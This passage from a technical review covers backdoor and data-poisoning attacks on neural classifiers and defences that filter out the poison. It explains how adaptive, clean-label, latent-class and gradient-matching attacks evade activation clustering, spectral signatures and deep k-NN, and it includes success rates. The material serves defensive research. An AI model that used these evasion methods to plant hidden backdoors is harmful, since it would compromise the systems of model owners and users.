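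In the benign class, two of the three clean networks fell below the 35% limit, while one poisoned network passed. The researchers suggest three reasons for the failure: the poison kept its correct label, the backdoor worked for only one family, and apps within a class vary widely. The missed poison is weak evidence that this variety was a cause, because 2-means would probably miss a group making up 0.1% of a class anyway. The false alarm in the malware class is better evidence, because that class contained no poison to explain it.

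Datasets of code may have the same problem. In one test in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), only 0.3% of the examples in the smaller cluster were poisoned, so deleting that cluster would have removed almost entirely clean code.

Clean image classes can also look suspicious. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, studied natural backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers in networks trained on clean data. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one such network assign 94% of the ImageNet validation images to the same wrong class. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded networks.

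Tao and colleagues then ran activation clustering on sets of clean validation images, with and without added images carrying these triggers. Many of the clean sets had silhouette scores at least as high as those of the sets with triggers. They explain that natural triggers use features the network has learned from ordinary data, so the images that carry them do not stand out. The experiment tested new inputs rather than a poisoned training set, but it does show that a high silhouette score is weak evidence of poison. Filtering out poison also cannot remove a natural backdoor, because that backdoor does not come from poison.

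### An unknown class taught as part of a known one

Classes have natural subgroups, and an attacker can exploit this by adding a new one. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) describe an attack that uses no trigger. All the poison comes from a class that the classifier is not supposed to know about. The attacker labels these examples as one of the known classes, and the network learns to treat them as a variety of it. Yang, Miller and Kesidis suggest that someone could use this to get past an access control system or to have a foe classified as a friend.

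In tests of the attack on CIFAR-10, one of the ten classes was treated as unknown, and all its training images were given the label of another class, the target. Across all 90 possible pairs, the networks assigned 93.4% of new images from the unknown class to the target class. Accuracy on the nine known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% without the attack. On ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.6%. An ordinary test set would not reveal the attack, because it contains no images from the unknown class.

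This version of the attack violates both assumptions. CIFAR-10 classes are equal in size, so half of the images in the target class are poison, and the poisoned images form as natural a group as the clean ones. Suppose the target is cars and the unknown class is trucks. Clustering might separate the two perfectly, but a defender expects an even split from a clean class. Reclassification may not help either, because a network trained without the trucks has to assign them to one of the nine known classes and may well label them as cars. A person looking at the clusters would notice the trucks, but would still have to know whether "car" was meant to include them.

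The researchers similarly point out that finding a cluster does not show whether it is a valid class or mislabelled data. Their detector examines the trained network instead of the training data. It searches for an input that the network confidently assigns to a known class even though its embedding does not resemble the usual features of any known class. It needs 30 trusted images per class, and its AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet, while two older detectors scored no higher than 0.60. They did not test filters that remove training data, so it is unclear how well those would work, especially if the attacker used fewer images.

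### Why a filter has to assume something

Classical outlier detection starts from a description of the clean data, such as a Gaussian distribution. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody has such a description for photographs, and that without one there is no general way to tell a trigger from a natural feature.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. Other features work as triggers without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label a picture "deer".

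This is a problem for filters because two identical data sets can have different origins. In one, an attacker added the cats in hats, and in the other they came from a website for people who dress up their cats. A filter gets the same input both times and has to give the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of them.

This rules out a filter that works on every possible data set, though one could still work on most of the data sets defenders actually have. A defender may also know things that are not in the data, such as who supplied each picture. But the result does mean that every filter relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list several that can fail. Poison may not lie apart from clean data in embedding space. A trigger may not be small, as with the hat. Clean-label poison may not interfere with learning the clean data. Some defences with guarantees assume that a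 network can do well using only features that many examples share, but rare features often matter for accuracy.

The researchers propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. To define strength, let $g(k)$ measure how strongly a network favours the given label of an example with some feature, on average, when its training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

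$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

Suppose that $p$ training examples carry the trigger and that each network trains on a random fraction $\alpha$ of the data, so that it sees about $\alpha p$ of them. The assumption is that

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_{\text{other}}(\alpha p)$$

for some positive $\delta$ and every other feature that exactly $p$ examples share.

The argument for this is that a backdoor is useful only if the network learns it. The network should rarely give the attacker's answer when trained without poison and nearly always give it when trained with all the poison, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

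However, the steep part may not be at $\alpha p$. In one of the eight attacks the researchers tried, 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, and networks trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so well that more poison made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC for picking out the poison by strength was 0.61. Training on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would not know this.

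One method trains 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data and estimates how much each training image affects a network's output on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly reinforce one another, so the method searches for the set of images that do this most. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, the set of $p$ images that most reinforce one another is provably the poison, where $p$ is the number of poisoned images. Finding that set takes too long in practice, and the defender doesn't know $p$, so the method runs an approximate search many times with different set sizes and deletes the images selected most often, usually 10% of the data. The proof does not cover this approximate procedure.

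The table shows how often retrained networks correctly classified images carrying the trigger. A clean network would correctly classify about 86% of ordinary images.

| Filter | Four dirty-label attacks | Four clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% to 50% | 42% to 76% |
| Activation clustering | 11% to 49% | 51% to 83% |
| Spectral signatures | 13% to 78% | 72% to 86% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85% to 86% | 71% to 86% |
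| Strongest feature | 83% to 85% | 84% to 85% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked against all eight attacks. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points and required 100,000 training runs for each experiment. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poison does not help a network classify clean data, did slightly better against the dirty-label attacks but did not stop one of the clean-label attacks.

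With the new assumption, the defender no longer has to rely on embeddings or on a clean majority in each class. The defender still cannot use it to tell poison from a natural feature, because a clean data set has a strongest feature too. The method would still delete a tenth of the images in a clean data set, and if the strongest feature were a tennis ball, pictures of tennis balls would be among the first deleted.

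## Backdoor examples that resemble the rest of their class

An attacker can make poison harder to filter out by making its embeddings more like those of clean examples with the same label. The embedding filters described so far all need some gap between poisoned and clean embeddings. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the latent separability assumption. It holds that a network trained on poisoned data places the target class in two clusters, one clean and one poisoned, and every other class in a single cluster.

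Earlier backdoors had supported the assumption that poisoned examples sit apart from clean ones in embedding space. Qi and colleagues plotted the embeddings from nine of them, including several with triggers that are hard to see, and the poison was visibly separate in all nine.

### Why poison usually lies apart

One explanation, which Tran and colleagues gave for spectral signatures, is that the trigger has a large effect on the embedding because it must outweigh the picture's real features.

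The other explanation is that the trigger offers a shortcut. The sticker predicts the label perfectly, so the network can fit the poison with a rule that uses nothing it has learned about real speed-limit signs. Classifying poisoned images and classifying real signs are then almost unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes the two kinds of image towards similar embeddings. Tang and colleagues found evidence of such a rule in their traffic-sign networks, which gave the target label to nearly all random pictures that carried the trigger.

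Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show how the shortcut arises in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two normally distributed classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and gives those examples the other label. The classifier assigns a class according to the sign of

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

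The first term weighs the whole input, as a linear classifier would. The second responds only to a single direction $u$, which the researchers set to the direction that best picks up the trigger. Training on clean data gives $\beta = 0$, so this second term does nothing. For a small amount of poison and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes,

$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2,$$

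where $S$ is half the distance between the class means and $A$ is the size of the trigger, both measured relative to the ordinary variation within a class. The poison has therefore created a trigger detector that was not there before.

The detector also explains the gap, because the feature $(u\cdot x)^2$ averages 1 on clean examples and $1 + A^2$ on examples with the trigger. If $A$ is 5, the averages are 1 and 26, so an embedding that included this feature would separate the two groups easily. Learning the detector changes clean accuracy only in proportion to $\pi^2$, so the network loses very little accuracy.

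The detector helps an attacker a lot. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same success rate without the detector, but only about three times as strong with it. In a version with settings taken from handwritten threes and eights, the same trigger at $\pi = 0.01$ succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it.

Fixing $u$ in advance is an idealisation, but when Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ too, it stayed 60% to 95% aligned with the best direction. The model supports the shortcut explanation, but it has only one nonlinear unit, so it doesn't predict how wide the gap will be in a deep network.

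### Triggers that work on only one class

Under both explanations, the gap should shrink if the trigger alone does not decide the label, because the network would then have to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. Tang and colleagues tested this with source-specific backdoors, which work only on images from chosen classes. For example, a sticker might make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a warning sign. The network learns this distinction from cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels.

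Cover samples largely restricted the trigger to the source class. When all the poison came from one class and there were no cover samples, the networks gave the target label to 55% to 67% of trigger-carrying traffic signs from all classes. When cover samples made up 0.1% of the training set, the networks gave that label to only 12% of trigger-carrying signs from outside the source class, and when cover samples made up 1%, to under 5%. The attack still succeeded on at least 96% of images from the source class.

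Activation clustering wrongly flagged far more clean classes when the backdoors were source-specific. The researchers trained 1,376 traffic-sign networks with ordinary backdoors and another 1,376 with source-specific ones, covering all 43 classes as targets. They set the filter's threshold to flag 95% of the target classes. At that setting, it flagged no clean classes when the backdoors were ordinary and 77.5% of them when the backdoors were source-specific. On CIFAR-10, the share of clean classes flagged rose from zero to 21.1%. The researchers' own filter, SCAn, also uses information from the other classes. It wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes in the traffic-sign test.

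Tang and colleagues based their claim that clean and poisoned images had become hard to distinguish partly on plots of the first two principal components, where the two groups overlapped. But groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in others. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, training with the usual random flips and crops, the two groups were clearly separated, and SPECTRE removed all of the poison.

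The spectral signatures defense gave mixed results. Tang and colleagues had dismissed it as a special version of activation clustering, without reporting a test. In the later experiments, it removed 97.5% of the source-specific poison from a traffic-sign data set, along with 17.8% of the clean images. On CIFAR-10 it removed 63% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 96% of the time after retraining. Cover samples alone therefore seem to weaken the separation between poisoned and clean examples without eliminating it.

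### Attacks designed to evade the filters

Other researchers had already hidden poison in embedding space by controlling training and making resemblance to clean examples part of the training objective. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who only contributes data could do the same. They designed two attacks, one that blends a faint image into the whole picture and one that adds small patches.

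In both attacks, the poison and cover samples come from all the classes. Two images of dogs may carry the trigger, one labelled as the target class and the other as a dog. Because they share the trigger and the true class, the network has to use other details of each picture to fit their labels. This should leave more of the picture's ordinary features in the embedding and prevent the trigger from dominating it. The attacks also vary the trigger so that the poisoned images are less likely to cluster together.

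The researchers compared these with six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack placed 150 poisoned images in the target class, just under 3% of it. Each result is an average over three runs. The researchers trained networks with and without random flips and crops, which can change how well a filter works, and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
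|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Different trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
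| Adaptive blended image | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped all six earlier attacks but neither of the new ones. Where a figure is close to one third or two thirds, the filter probably caught nearly all the poison in one or two of the three runs and none in the others.

The researchers also computed silhouette scores for the target class, using knowledge of which images were poisoned. The scores were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the earlier attacks and about 0.1 for the adaptive ones, so the adaptive attacks did bring the poisoned and clean images closer together.

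Spectral signatures deleted 225 images from each class, about 4% of the class, so deleting at random would have removed about 4% of the poisoned images. The method did better, removing 10% and 13.3% of them, but that is only 15 and 20 of the 150 poisoned images.

SPECTRE may have caught no poisoned images for a different reason. It deletes images only from the class it scores as most suspicious. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class would have caught six or seven poisoned ones per run on average. Catching none in three runs suggests that SPECTRE picked the wrong class, though the poisoned images could also have been unusually close to the centre of the target class.

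Results on traffic signs support the same conclusion. SPECTRE removed none of the poison in three of the four earlier attacks that the researchers tried, while spectral signatures, which filters every class, removed between 71% and 97.5%. The classes in that data set are very unequal in size, which may have caused SPECTRE to choose the wrong class to filter. A defender who can tolerate losing clean data might do better to run SPECTRE's scoring on every class, but the researchers did not test this.

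The adaptive attacks also worked on other datasets and network designs, though less uniformly. On ten classes of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones. Spectral signatures removed 43% and 74% of the adaptive poison from the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the same defense removed more than half of the adaptive poison with a VGG-16 and about 3% with a MobileNet. How well an attacker can hide poison therefore depends partly on which network the defender chooses.

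### What evasion costs the attacker

The blended attack succeeded less often as it became harder to detect. With the less uniform trigger but no cover samples, it succeeded 89% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison. With 150 cover samples, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison. With more cover samples, SPECTRE removed none, but at 450 the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time.

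The attacker also has to supply these extra images. The adaptive attacks in the table used 150 and 300 cover samples on top of the 150 poisoned images. A class-by-class filter is unlikely to remove the cover samples, because they are correctly labeled and grouped with their own classes. When the ordinary attacks used 300 poisoned images instead, SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of them in every attack tested at that size.

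Neither part of the design was enough alone. Cover samples with a uniform trigger reduced the attack's success rate to 52%, and SPECTRE then removed 28% of the poison, reducing it further to 32.5%. Using less poison was not enough either. When an ordinary blended attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 9%.

The filters began to catch the adaptive attacks as the number of poisoned images grew towards 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggest that with so many examples the network learns a strong trigger signal despite the cover samples. Detection would get somewhat easier even if the gap stayed the same, because increasing the poison from 150 to 1,000 images raises its share of the class from about 3% to 17%, which multiplies the variance it adds, $e(1-e)|D|^2$, by about five. This helps defenders little, because 150 images were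 already enough for a working backdoor.

Some separation between poisoned and clean images also remained. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, telling it which images were poisoned, to find the boundary that best separates the two groups. The groups were much closer together than in the ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. A defender does not know which images are poisoned, so this shows only that there is still a difference to find. Researchers have since used the adaptive blended attack to test newer detectors, as in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025).

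Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who only supplies data can remove the remaining separation between poisoned and clean examples. An experiment in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives one reason to doubt it. The attack used a special objective to make poisoned and clean features alike. It succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, but 1.9% of the time when the defender's training method sent the two kinds of feature through different branches of the network. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of transferring the resemblance to a network trained without the attacker's objective.

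At least one attack that escaped these filters was still vulnerable to another defence. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers from a trained network and then trains the network to ignore them, reduced the adaptive patch attack's success rate to 2.2% but left the adaptive blended attack's at 72.4%.

### Clean-label backdoors

The poisoned examples in a clean-label backdoor are correctly labeled, so only the trigger can set their embeddings apart from the rest of their class.

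This resemblance makes the trigger harder to teach as well as harder to find. The network can already classify a clean-label image correctly from its contents, so it learns the trigger less readily. Some attackers respond by making the contents hard to recognise, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. But this also separates the poisoned images from the rest of their class again. The clean-label attack in the table worked this way, and SPECTRE removed all of its poison.

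In the table, spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the clean-label poison, a larger share than in four of the five other earlier attacks. But the attack still succeeded 41% of the time after retraining, with an average of about eight poisoned images left. These results only partly support *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey that describes clean-label poison as defeating simple spectral filters. A correct label does not guarantee that poison will blend in, but a filter may have to find almost all of it to stop the attack.

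### When natural variation hides the trigger

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack that adds the same faint pattern to ordinary images of the target class without making them hard to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time with 20 poisoned images. The same trigger made a network trained on clean data choose the target class 5.2% of the time. With 20 images each, none of the nine earlier clean-label attacks in the comparison exceeded 35%, and most stayed below 1%.

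The researchers then tried to find the poison with several filters. FLARE, one of the newer ones, clusters information from many layers of the network instead of a single embedding.

| | CIFAR-10 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 20 | 520 |
| Class poison fraction | 0.4% | 40% |
| Attack success, no filter | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| Poison found by spectral signatures | 0% | 0% |
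| Clean images flagged by spectral signatures | 15% | 19% |
| Poison found by FLARE | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of spectral signatures to the direction it uses, which is the one along which the target class's embeddings vary most. Because the trigger is weak and the label is correct, the poison's embeddings shift only slightly. The direction of greatest variation therefore reflects some ordinary difference between the class's images, and the filter deletes clean images that are unusual in that respect.

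On CIFAR-10, the small number of poisoned images could explain this even if they don't especially resemble the rest of their class. When 0.4% of a class is poisoned, $e(1-e)$ is about 0.004, so the squared gap would have to be about 250 times the variance of a natural difference for the poison to add as much variance.

The ImageNet result is more informative because poison made up 40% of the class. At that fraction, $e(1-e)$ is 0.24, close to its maximum, and a squared gap of about four times the natural variance would be enough. The filter still failed, which suggests that the gap was small compared with the ordinary variation between images.

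Overlap with the clean data does not fully explain why the filter caught none of the 520 poisoned images, since deleting 19% of the class at random would have caught roughly 100 of them. The poison probably lay closer to the centre than many clean images did along the direction the filter used, as in the one-pixel attack that Hayase and colleagues tested. A network that relies partly on the trigger may respond less to an image's other features, which would make poisoned images vary less along natural directions.

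Filters that look for a second group in the class did no better. SCAn flags a class when its score exceeds about 7.4, but the target class scored 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images overlapped heavily with the clean ones and were shifted only slightly. PoisonSpot, which was built for clean-label attacks and tracks how each example affects training, found an average of one of the 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and flagged 74% of the clean data.

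Even a much better filter, one that caught 19 of the 20 poisoned images, could leave a backdoor that usually works. When Yang and colleagues poisoned a single CIFAR-10 image, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The speech-command attack described earlier, by contrast, needed a few dozen recordings.

Blurring can weaken the attack without using embeddings, because the trigger consists of very fine detail. Strong blurring reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% on CIFAR-10 and 10–13% on ImageNet, but also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. A coarser trigger brought the success rate back above 50% on both data sets but required more poison. The number of poisoned images rose from 20 to 100 on CIFAR-10, and poison made up half of the target class on ImageNet.

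## Clean-label poison aimed at a single test input

Some attackers want a model to misclassify one particular input, such as a photograph of their own suitcase. They make small changes to a few training images from another class but keep the labels correct. They don't need a trigger, so they don't alter the chosen input.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a frog (the true class) as a ship (the target class). The poison then consists of slightly altered pictures of ships, labelled as ships. These pictures can cause the mistake in two ways, and a filter applied within the ship class is much more likely to work against one than the other.

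### Feature collision

In feature collision, the attacker alters an image of a ship so that it still looks like a ship to a person, but its embedding is close to that of the frog image the attacker wants misclassified. A classifier that learns to label this embedding as a ship will probably label the frog as a ship too.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested such an attack on a publicly available image network. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image among 1,801 training images made the network misclassify the target image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had more weights than there were training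 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

The attack is harder when the whole network trains on the poison. In one example, training changed the network's earlier layers so that the poisoned image's embedding returned to its own class, and the chosen image's embedding stayed in its own class too. An attack with 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the chosen image blended in, made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The chosen image's embedding then moved into the target class along with the poison.

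Whether colliding poison looks out of place in its labeled class probably depends on which network produces the embeddings. A network that has never trained on the poison should place it among examples of another class, but training on the suspect data may have moved it back among examples of its labeled class.

Later versions use several poisoned images per attack. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, arrange the poisoned images' embeddings around that of the chosen image. A linear classifier that labels all of them as ships must also label anything between them as a ship. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, put the chosen image at the centre of the group, which makes the attack more likely to work on networks the attacker has not seen. In a benchmark they report, the attack used 25 poisoned images among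 2,500 and succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the frozen layers. When the victim trained a network from scratch, it succeeded about 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on networks trained from scratch. Each training step changes the network's weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the current examples, which is determined by the gradient of that error. Adding the chosen frog to the training set with the label "ship" would train the network to make the mistake directly. The attacker instead alters images of real ships so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled frog's would. As the network learns to classify the altered ships, it also learns to classify the frog as a ship.

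The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and 80% of the time with 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned.

These averages hide large differences between target images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, once for each of the nine wrong classes, and retrained eight times per attack. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it worked every time in 59% of the 900 cases and less than 40% of the time in 17%. They also tried smaller amounts of poison on photographs of dogs. With 50 poisoned images, or 1% of a class, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on dogs that clean networks had classified correctly throughout training and 66% of the time on dogs that clean networks often got wrong, though a clean network might have misclassified some of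 the latter anyway.

Gradient matching does not require the poison to be near the chosen image in embedding space. Geiping and colleagues found that, in a network trained on the poison, the poisoned images were about as far from the centre of their class as clean ones were and did not cluster around the chosen image.

### Small groups and the covariance of a class

Colliding poison is labeled "ship" but its embeddings lie among those of frogs, so each poisoned image should be an outlier in its class. But there may be too few poisoned images for a filter that relies on the class covariance to detect. With 50 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the class poison fraction is 1%, and the separation condition given earlier requires a squared gap of 600 times the variance limit $s^2$.

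The table applies this to the earlier worked example, where $s^2$ is 1 and the gap is 12. The figures for activation clustering come from the earlier rough estimate.

| Poisoned images in a class of 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class poison fraction | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Squared gap that guarantees separation | 120 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Squared gap available | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Variance the poison adds along the gap | 6.84 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
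| Gap needed by activation clustering | 6 | 13 | 42 |
| Gap available | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With 50 poisoned images, the variance along the gap is about 2.4, which a natural difference between ships could easily exceed. With five, the poison adds less variance than the noise threshold, which is about 0.9 for embeddings of 4,096 numbers. In the dogs-and-fish attack, which added one poisoned image to 900 clean ones, the guarantee would require a squared gap of about 5,400.

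A filter may succeed without the guarantee, and whitening might help if clean ships vary little along the line from ships to frogs.

For gradient-matched poison, the gap between poisoned and clean examples in embedding space may be close to zero. If so, a larger share of poison in the class would not make filtering much easier.

### Tests of filters within the class

No published work seems to have tested spectral signatures or activation clustering on this kind of poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested activation clustering and SPECTRE, but only against backdoors. Other researchers have tested simpler filters that look for outliers in each class.

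Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested two of these filters against 16 feature collision attacks, each of which added 50 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class. The embeddings came from a network trained only on clean data, which many defenders would not have. Removing the 1% of each class furthest from its centre caught 395 of the 800 poisoned images, and half of the attacks still worked. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of a class, caught 168.

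The distance filter did far better in a second test, where the defender fine-tuned a network on only 50 images per class and five of the ships were poisoned. Removing a tenth of each class caught 509 of 510 poisoned images. Peri and colleagues call the difference surprising, but class size may explain much of it. In both tests, the filter removed about as many images from the target class as there were poisoned ones, so each clean image further out than the poison was removed in place of a poisoned one. If 0.5% of clean images are that far out, a class of 5,000 has 25 of them, which would make up half of the 50 images removed, while a class with 45 clean images will usually have none.

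Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning test with their own attack and varied the amount of poison. With five poisoned images, removing a tenth of each class cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 0.25%. With ten, the same filter only cut it from 58% to 37.5%. All five images it removed from the ship class were poisoned, so its ranking was no worse, but it removed too few images to catch the other five. Removing a fifth of each class stopped the attack but also discarded about 90 of the 490 clean images.

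When 25 images were poisoned, they made up half of the class, the fraction at which filtering by distance from the class mean stops working. Removing 40% of the data reduced the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

The test of filtering against gradient matching is less informative. Geiping and colleagues looked for outliers in embedding space when 4% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, and their counts imply that 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the class were poisoned. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 expected from random deletion. The researchers conclude that filtering is little better than guessing. But with 40% of the class poisoned, a filter based on distance from the class mean would work poorly even if the poisoned images were far from the clean ones, so the result does not show how well it would work against a small number of poisoned images.

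Xu and colleagues go further and write that attacks on single inputs leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They advise defenders to identify and protect the most vulnerable inputs. Their description fits gradient matching better than feature collision, which the distance filter detected almost perfectly in small fine-tuning sets.

### Deep k-NN filtering

Peri and colleagues proposed deep k-NN, which works much like the nearest-neighbour defence described earlier. It removes a training example unless its label is the most common, or tied for most common, among the $k$ nearest embeddings in the whole data set. A poisoned ship whose embedding lies among the frogs has mostly frogs for neighbours, so the filter removes it. Ships may still be the most common class around an unusual but genuine ship far from the centre of its class, in which case the filter keeps it.

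In the test with 50 poisoned images per attack, deep k-NN removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. In the fine-tuning test, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. None of the attacks worked after filtering.

The choice of $k$ matters because poisoned images can vouch for one another. If $n$ poisoned ships lie close together among the frogs, each has up to $n-1$ neighbours that are also poisoned and also labelled as ships. When the other neighbours are all frogs, there are at least $k-n+1$ of them, and they outnumber the ships once

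$$k \ge 2n-1.$$

So $k$ should be at least about twice the number of poisoned images. The results Aghakhani and colleagues report for their attack closely follow this rule. The table gives averages over 50 chosen images and eight networks.

| $k$ | Removed, of 5 poisoned | Attack success | Removed, of 10 poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 42.5% | none | 57.8% |
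| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 46.8% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

A defender does not know $n$, but can choose a large $k$ to be safe. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the number of examples in a class. Beyond that, the neighbourhood of a clean example includes so many images from other classes that the filter starts to remove clean data. In their tests, accuracy fell slightly when $k$ exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times.

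### When the neighbours do not outvote the poison

Deep k-NN relies on training images from the chosen image's true class to outvote the poison. If the data contain more poisoned ships than frogs, the frogs cannot outvote them at any $k$. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most of the poison went undetected in that case.

A small true class can weaken the defence even when there is little poison, because a large neighbourhood may contain every frog and still contain more ships. With $k$ at 100 and 50 images in each of the other classes, Peri and colleagues found that the defence became less reliable when there were fewer than about 35 frogs. Copying the frogs until their class was as large as the others restored nearly perfect protection. They tested this only for a small true class. If the poison were in the small class, copying would multiply the poison too.

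The target image may also belong to none of the known classes, as when someone wants an access system to accept a stranger's face. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by trying to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label photographs of flowers as ships. There was no flower class to outvote the poison, and the neighbours came from several classes, which split the opposing vote. Setting $k$ to 50 had completely stopped the attack on a frog, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a $k$ above 150, three times the class size. The filter then discarded more than 70 of the 500 training images, 45 of them clean.

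Peri and colleagues warn that the filter may not work on poison that does not cluster near the target image's class. For example, ship images poisoned by gradient matching can stay among other ship images in embedding space, so their labels match their neighbors' and the filter may not remove them.

### Newer results for deep k-NN

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* reported in 2024 that the filter missed most of the poison and removed many clean images. Han and colleagues got similar results in October 2026. They poisoned 500 images in one CIFAR-10 class and set $k$ to the class size of 5,000, well above twice the number of poisoned images. The ranges in the table cover three limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel.

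| Attack | Poison removed, of 500 | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34 to 115 | 15% to 35% | 0% to 10% | 95% | 94% to 95% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 65 to 219 | 95% to 100% | 0% to 20% | 95% | 94% to 95% |
| Gradient matching | 19 to 56 | 75% to 100% | 5% to 10% | 95% | 90% |

The filter caught less than half of the poison in every case, compared with over 99% in the original tests. One reason may be that many of the poisoned images had not moved far enough in embedding space to be among images of another class. For all three attacks, the filter caught more poison when the attacker could change the pixels more. Peri and colleagues had also counted only attacks that worked without a defence, whereas most of the feature collision attacks here failed even without one. The network that supplied the embeddings could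 also matter, but Han and colleagues do not state which one they used.

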